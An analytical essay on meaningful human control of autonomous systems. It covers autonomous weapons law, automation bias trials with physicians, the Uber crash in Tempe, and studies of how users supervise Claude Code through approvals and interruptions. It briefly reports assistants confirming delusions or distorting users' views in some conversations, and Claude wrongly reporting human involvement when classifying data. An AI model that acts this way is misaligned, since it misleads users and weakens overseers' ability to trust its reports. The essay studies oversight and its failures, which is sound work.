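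Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, tries to reconcile researchers' different versions of the concept. He reviews work on defence, automated driving and healthcare, along with related ideas such as certification. From these he derives nine principles, including tracking and tracing, and a framework that could apply to any autonomous system.

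The framework ranks the influences on a machine by how directly they affect it. The user and any remote supervisor are closest, and exercise "proximal" control while the machine is running. Designers, manufacturers and trainers come next, together with the machine's physical surroundings. Governments, regulators and the wider society are furthest away, and exercise "distal" control through things like laws and public pressure.

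Calvert's main addition to the levels of control that Flemisch and colleagues describe is an account of how control changes over time. After the accident with the bicycle, public anger might lead the regulator to require new tests, and the manufacturer might then retrain the software and issue an update. Calvert calls this distal updating. In proximal updating, the driver gets better at supervising the car through experience, or the car learns from new data. He also adds redundancy, a backup in case the person and the machine together fail, which the two original conditions do not mention.

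Calvert presents updating as a way to improve control, but updates can also weaken it. A driver whose car receives new software overnight may know only its old limits. A car that keeps learning may start behaving in ways its designer never tested. Someone therefore needs to check again who understands the system after every important update. The framework helps identify people who could do this, but it cannot ensure that any of them will.

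### One phrase, several demands

Some philosophers object that "meaningful human control" covers so many demands that two people can both insist on it and want different things. The human might be the designer, the operator, the government or the person the system affects. The control might be over the data that trains a system, what the system does, or where people may use it.

Early in the diplomatic debate, UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, noticed that Article 36 had asked for control over individual attacks but that others were leaving those words out. This made it unclear whether the others wanted control over attacks, weapon systems or the systems' critical functions. The difference matters because a minister who decides which weapons an army may own has some control over the weapons without controlling any particular attack.

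The tracking and tracing conditions answer part of the objection. They explain what makes control meaningful, and the person in control can be anyone involved in designing or using the system, provided that somebody understands it and accepts responsibility. Under these conditions, a machine would not be under human control simply because it reasoned like a decent human being. It might meet the tracking condition, but it would fail the tracing condition if nobody understood it.

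The two conditions don't specify what people should control, and they include no protections for the people a system affects. In the hiring example, applicants never see their scores. Even if the system tracked the employer's reasons perfectly, and the employer understood it and accepted responsibility, an applicant would have no way to correct a mistake. If she called for meaningful human control, she might mean a right to see and challenge her score, which neither condition requires. The phrase is still usable, but anyone who uses it should say who is to control what, and for whose benefit.

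### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates human control, though it does not use that phrase. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to stop the system with a button or something similar. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

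Article 14 requires the supervisor to understand the system, which brings it much closer to tracing than requiring only a stop button would. But it focuses on supervision during use, when it may be too late to correct the designers' mistakes.

These duties do not yet apply. Most were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them. That law took effect on July 27, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 14 will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in areas such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Cars remain under separate vehicle rules, but the European Commission must take Article 14 into account when it writes new vehicle rules for AI. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes.

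International humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons. It requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. For over a decade, governments have been discussing more specific rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers.

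The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva early on November 21, 2026, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome. It wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and restricts the rest.

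About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal, as The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) notes. The lack of agreement therefore reflects this procedure and the interests of a few military powers more than states' ability to regulate the technology. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did with landmines in 1997, although the countries opposed to binding rules would probably not join.

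Until states agree on more specific rules, a commander who uses an autonomous weapon must obey the same humanitarian law as one who uses a rifle. But no treaty on autonomous weapons specifies how well she must understand the weapon before activating it.

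## Whether people can intervene once a system is acting

An airport train can run with nobody in the control room if engineers have already made it safe, but many automated systems still depend on someone to watch and step in. According to premise 4, people cannot do this effectively once the systems are running. To intervene, a supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, know what to do about it and do it in time. Psychologists questioned whether people could do these things long before anyone used AI to pick out targets or write software.

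### The person left to watch

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate work because they consider people unreliable, and then leave people the tasks the designers could not automate. In a chemical plant, this usually means watching the automatic controls and taking over when they fail.

Automation makes it harder both to monitor a system and to take over from it. Bainbridge cited research suggesting that even motivated people can watch a display on which almost nothing happens for only about half an hour before their attention lapses. An operator who seldom runs the plant by hand also gets out of practice, and then has to take over just when something unusual has gone wrong. She may not know what state the plant is in. Operators who controlled a plant by hand used to arrive well before their shift to get a feel for how it was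 running, but an operator responding to an alarm has no time to do this.

Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for part of each shift, or giving them time on a simulator. Her advice assumes that engineers can keep intervention possible if they plan for it.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested a related problem in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students performed a simulated flight task, some with a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, while the instruments were always right and visible to everyone. Students with the computer missed events that it did not report, and followed some of its wrong recommendations even though the instruments contradicted them.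 Students without the computer did better at monitoring.

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* applies two terms from psychology to clinical work. A psychologist makes an omission error if she fails to act because the AI did not prompt her, and a commission error if she follows its advice against her own evidence. Omission errors are probably harder to prevent, because nothing appears on the screen for her to question.

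### Three limits on the operator of a weapon

The political theorist Elke Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, argues that AI-supported weapons leave people less and less room to act as moral agents. She focuses mainly on weapons that still have a human in the decision chain. The US Army's ATLAS programme, for example, aims to let the crew of a ground vehicle find, identify and engage targets three times faster than they can by hand. Its software picks out "objects of interest" from sensor data, and a person chooses among them.

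Schwarz relies on the theory of responsibility behind the tracking and tracing conditions, but she thinks three limits make its requirements very hard for an operator to meet.

The cognitive limit comes from how people think when they work with computers. They can reason deliberately, but for routine tasks they rely on quick, automatic reasoning, which fits fragments into a familiar story and ignores what is missing. If a screen marks a van as a possible threat and two men then carry a heavy box from it into a house, an operator who has accepted the label may see a delivery of weapons, though the box could just as well contain a washing machine. People also tend to treat a sophisticated machine as the expert and themselves as the novice. Experience with a system could help, but software updates may change it before the operator has learned what mistakes to expect.

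The epistemic limit is on what the operator can find out, however carefully she thinks. An AI system works only with what someone has turned into data, and its designers may be unable to explain how it reached a result. Schwarz compares this with taking orders from a human commander. An operator who has served under him may know his prejudices and so question an order that mainly affects people with darker skin. She has no such knowledge of a model whose bias comes from its training images.

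People may not have time to intervene. Phalanx, an automated system that defends ships, detects, evaluates and responds to a threat within seconds. Schwarz quotes Norbert Wiener's warning that if a machine acts faster than we can follow, we may not know when to turn it off until it is too late. She adds that a system that recommends actions also creates a sense of urgency, because a suggested target seems to require a response.

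The limits also reinforce one another. An opaque system takes longer to check, and an operator with less time will rely more on quick reasoning.

The temporal limit is real, but it applies only if people have decided to use a system that acts too fast for them to intervene. A ship's crew facing an enemy missile may have no alternative, but an army that wants to find tanks three times faster has more choice, even if it fears that its enemies will be faster still. The epistemic limit is partly a matter of degree, since human commanders can hide their reasons too. Schwarz herself conceded in the ICRC's *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems* that training and experience might overcome the cognitive limit, though she doubted they would with AI.

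Schwarz thinks the demand for meaningful human control can preserve a minimum of human involvement, so she does not conclude that people should give up. She also values the demand as an answer to the claim that full autonomy is inevitable. She makes a philosophical argument and cites experiments but ran none herself, so the paper does not establish how often the cognitive limit stops people from intervening.

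### Doctors with a fallible adviser

Researchers can't give soldiers wrong targets to study how they respond, so some evidence comes from giving doctors wrong advice about fictional patients. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 percent chose to consult them.

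Half the physicians received six unaltered recommendations. The other half received the same six, but the researchers had inserted errors into three. Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. Scores averaged 84.9 percent with unaltered advice and 73.3 percent with the flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95 percent confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the flawed ones lowered scores by about 28 points per case.

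The physicians had more than 12 minutes per case, so extreme time pressure of the kind Schwarz describes cannot explain the result. But the trial had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may reflect the lack of good advice on three cases rather than harm from bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes another simulated study, which compared the performance of 223 healthcare professionals with and without AI advice. Correct advice helped them a great deal, and wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

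Experience gives people some protection against a system's wrong suggestions. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent, so even they misjudged more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. Radiologists would probably stop trusting a product that was wrong this often in practice, but they might find rarer mistakes harder to notice.

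Having a system show its reasons so that people can check them may not be enough to prevent errors. *From model failure to system harm* reports a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points, and image-based explanations did not significantly protect against this effect.

Citations can make people less likely to reject a system's wrong advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared the answers that 46 physicians gave with and without a language model. When the model was wrong, the physicians resisted its advice 92 percent of the time if they thought none of its sources supported it, but only 35 percent of the time if they thought at least one did. Perceived support also raised their acceptance of correct advice from 34 to 77 percent. The physicians judged for themselves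 whether a source was supportive, so some may have found one convincing because they already believed the answer. Still, a careful supervisor ought to read the sources, and doing so did not reliably help these physicians recognize when to intervene.

The same study found that the model raised doctors' overall accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. If control means getting the result one prefers, a doctor who wants the right diagnosis has gained some control on average, even though she may be poor at spotting the model's mistakes. But a patient whose case the model got wrong has lost a safeguard that everybody assumed was there.

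Better design can help people intervene. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one approach in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained physicians. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, and the researchers had put errors in three of its recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a score and a red, amber or green light. The score was the average of ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning.

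The improvement could be quite small, since the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points. It is also unclear whether the light made physicians think harder or only showed them which answers to reject. If it only showed them which answers to reject, they had moved some of their trust from one model to three others. That may be better, because three different models are less likely to make the same mistake, but physicians would be no better at catching a mistake that all the models made.

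### What the supervisor could do in Tempe

Unlike doctors in an experiment, a person supervising a moving car may have no recommendation to consider and no time to think. On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car was travelling at a little over 40 miles per hour. The operator at the wheel was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary.

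The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in its 2019 report on the crash that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as other things, including a bicycle. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it never correctly predicted where she was going. Uber had not designed the software to allow for pedestrians who cross the road away from a crossing.

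The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting in an emergency, to prevent violent manoeuvres after a false alarm. The car therefore sounded its warning only 0.2 seconds before the impact. Volvo had built the car with its own emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever the test system was driving.

The warning sounded a fifth of a second before the impact, too late for the operator to do anything useful. At 43 miles per hour, a driver who takes a second and a half to react and then brakes hard needs about 55 metres to stop, a distance the car covers in just under three seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. But this operator had been glancing at her phone throughout the trip, and looked up about a second before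 the impact.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also criticised Uber for poor safety culture and Arizona for insufficient oversight of testing. Uber had stopped putting a second person in each test car. A camera faced the operator, but Uber's managers seldom reviewed the recordings, so they did little about the loss of attention that Bainbridge had described 35 years before. After the crash, Uber brought back the second person and began monitoring operators' attention as they drove.

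Uber's managers therefore had months to intervene, while the operator had a few seconds. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for holding the company criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares people like this operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure although she had only limited control over it. Here the person protects the technology and its makers' reputation by taking the blame.

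Tempe fits this description only in part. The operator could have prevented the death or made it less likely, and watching the road was her job, so blaming her is partly justified. The description fits better if people blame only her, because Uber had put her alone in a car that very rarely required her to intervene, and had turned off another safeguard that might have helped. She would have been a much clearer example if she had been watching the road and Herzberg had stepped out half a second before the impact.

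### Approving what an agent does

Supervisors of AI agents often have more time to intervene, because many agents work on a computer and can wait for permission. Anthropic's Claude Code, which writes software and runs commands for its users, originally asked them to approve each action by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 percent of these requests.

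A high approval rate is not worrying by itself, since most commands are harmless. To find out whether people were reading the commands, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. During the session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, but approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

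Anthropic was testing an automated check to replace these requests, and the check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. In August 2026 the company made it the default for most individual and small-team subscribers. Anthropic had an interest in a result that favoured the change. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files were at risk. But even if real users were three times as careful, they would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

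People seem to think harder about some questions than others. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 percent of its individual requests. A plan gives people more to disagree with, so the higher rate doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully. People may also find it easier to tell whether a plan suits their project than whether a line of code will delete the wrong folder.

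Users can also let the agent work and interrupt it when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions, found that people come to rely on this more as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in roughly 20 percent of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions behind them, this rose to over 40 percent. Yet experienced users also interrupted more, in around 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people who had used it about ten times. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

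Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in. This is plausible and fits Bainbridge's view that operators need practice. But as Anthropic acknowledges, experienced users may also be setting harder tasks that need more correction. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. In 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent, the user had already got enough help.

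The main gap in these figures is that they leave out the mistakes nobody interrupted. A supervisor who stops an agent nine times in a hundred may be catching nearly all of its mistakes or hardly any. The experiment with paid testers does include missed dangers, but in an artificial setting and only for approvals.

The agent sometimes stops to ask a question, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. This lets people intervene without watching constantly, but only when the system detects that it needs help. In Tempe, the car's software detected the danger far too late to ask for help.

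Unlike the operator in Tempe, users of a coding agent can also often undo what the agent did. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1 percent of turns ran for more than 45 minutes. A programmer who returns from lunch can't prevent what the agent has already done, but she can test the code and restore an earlier version. On Anthropic's service for outside developers, only 0.8 percent of agents' actions appeared to be irreversible.

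Outsiders have no access to the records, so only Anthropic could have done this research on such a scale, and no one else can check it. Claude made many of the classifications, including whether a human was involved in an action, and Anthropic found that Claude sometimes reported a human where there was none. The company could not see what customers did with the results, so some agents may have had more supervision than it could detect. The data also come mostly from software development, where people can run a program to see if it works. A lawyer checking a contract drafted by an agent may have to redo much of the work.

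### Handing over the judgement

A person who asks an assistant for advice can easily intervene, because nothing happens until she acts on the advice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where people might be giving up their judgement anyway. They used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations people had with it in one week of December 2025. The first two authors worked at Anthropic.

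The researchers consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are false, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. Conversations rarely reveal a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured whether a conversation could disempower the user. For example, they looked for assistants that confirmed delusions and users who asked whether they were good people.

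Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant could seriously distort someone's view of reality, occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, an illustrative figure the researchers chose, that would be 76,000 a day. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1 percent of those about software.

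In one group of conversations, the assistant wrote complete romantic messages, including the emojis, and specified how many hours to wait before sending them. Users appeared to send the messages mostly unchanged and came back for the next one. Some people regretted sending messages the assistant had drafted, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs that users had acted against their values in only 0.018 percent of conversations, but this is probably an underestimate, because few people return to tell an assistant what they regret.

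Following advice is not disempowering in itself. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because she has GPS. She has lost a skill but no power that matters to her. A shy person might also ask for help with a love letter and send exactly what she meant. Researchers usually have only the conversation, which could look the same if she had sent something she didn't mean.

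They also found that users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to conversations in general. Many of these users seem to have liked the responses, whereas people in Yang's investment experiment may not have noticed that the assistant had altered their letter. An override button does little for users who are happy to defer, at least until they regret it.

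These data can show that a pattern exists and roughly how common it is among one company's users, but not whether the assistant caused it, because nobody knows what the same people would have done after talking to a friend. The ratings are also approximate. Claude's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95 percent of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so Claude could have rated many moderate cases as severe or the reverse. The problem seemed to grow during 2025 in conversations that users gave feedback on. Sharma and colleagues do not claim to know why, and the kind of people who give feedback may have changed.

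### Limits set beforehand

In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) argues against sceptics such as Schwarz that people can have meaningful control over a weapon that nobody can guide or stop after its release. If control required a person to supervise every attack as it happened, armies would have to give up automated missile defences they have used for decades. For Wood, the important thing is who sets the rules the weapon will follow.

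His main example is a weapon that finds tanks by radar, sound and vibrations in the ground. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. An officer who knows this can set limits that each rule out some of the things that could go wrong. She can keep the weapon away from building sites and use it on farmland only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. She can choose a model with a short range or a small warhead, and program it to shut down after an hour. She can also require a camera to confirm the target, or load a list of markings that identify things the weapon must not attack.

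Wood calls a machine will-extending if it carries out what a competent user has decided, and will-offloading if the user lets it decide for her. He thinks will-offloading is a greater danger with software that recommends targets, because the user sees the machine's answer before forming her own. An officer who approves every strike may therefore have less control than one who releases a weapon and cannot call it back. The experiments in medicine and with paid testers give some support to this claim, since having the final say did not ensure that people used it well.

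The distinction depends more on how people use a machine than on what kind of machine it is. Wood accepts that training and design can make a system that recommends targets a real help to judgement. An officer could also offload the decision about an unstoppable weapon by accepting whatever limits its software suggested. His argument covers only people who act in good faith and know their weapon well, and it excludes weapons that keep learning after release.

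Its hardest test is a case the officer did not foresee. In this example, she releases the tank-hunting weapon over farmland at midnight, to run for an hour, after checking that farmers there never work at night. But it has rained all week, more rain is due in the morning, and one farmer has gone out to save his wheat. His combine harvester is heavy and loud like a tank, so the weapon destroys it.

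Wood would probably say that the officer controlled the weapon but not the outcome, like a soldier who throws a grenade into a building the enemy is firing from and kills a civilian he could not see. Nobody fully controls outcomes, and Wood is right that bad luck doesn't prove a lack of control. If the officer could have learned about the harvest from a weather forecast, she was careless and is responsible.

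But a grenade explodes within seconds of leaving the soldier's hand, whereas this weapon left an hour in which the facts could change. Wood accepts that a longer delay requires greater precautions. Suppose the officer sees the harvester's lights on a drone's camera ten minutes after the release. She now knows exactly what is wrong and what she wants to happen, but she can't do anything about it. Her feedback loop ended when she released the weapon, so she has some influence over what it does but no longer controls it.

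The limits the officer set are still useful. The weapon cannot leave the area or attack anything the next day, and if it has only one warhead it cannot destroy a second harvester. She can set limits on time, place and quantity without knowing what will go wrong, so they can contain a mistake nobody predicted, just as a trading pause can stop a crash whose cause is still unknown.

The limits could not have saved this farmer. The officer would also have needed a way to call off the weapon and someone watching who could use it. The experiments suggest that this person would often fail, but even a supervisor who misses most mistakes can prevent a few that the limits do not cover. Where a communication link to the weapon is impractical, the officer can let it operate for ten minutes instead of an hour, which makes it less likely that a farmer will start his engine during that time.
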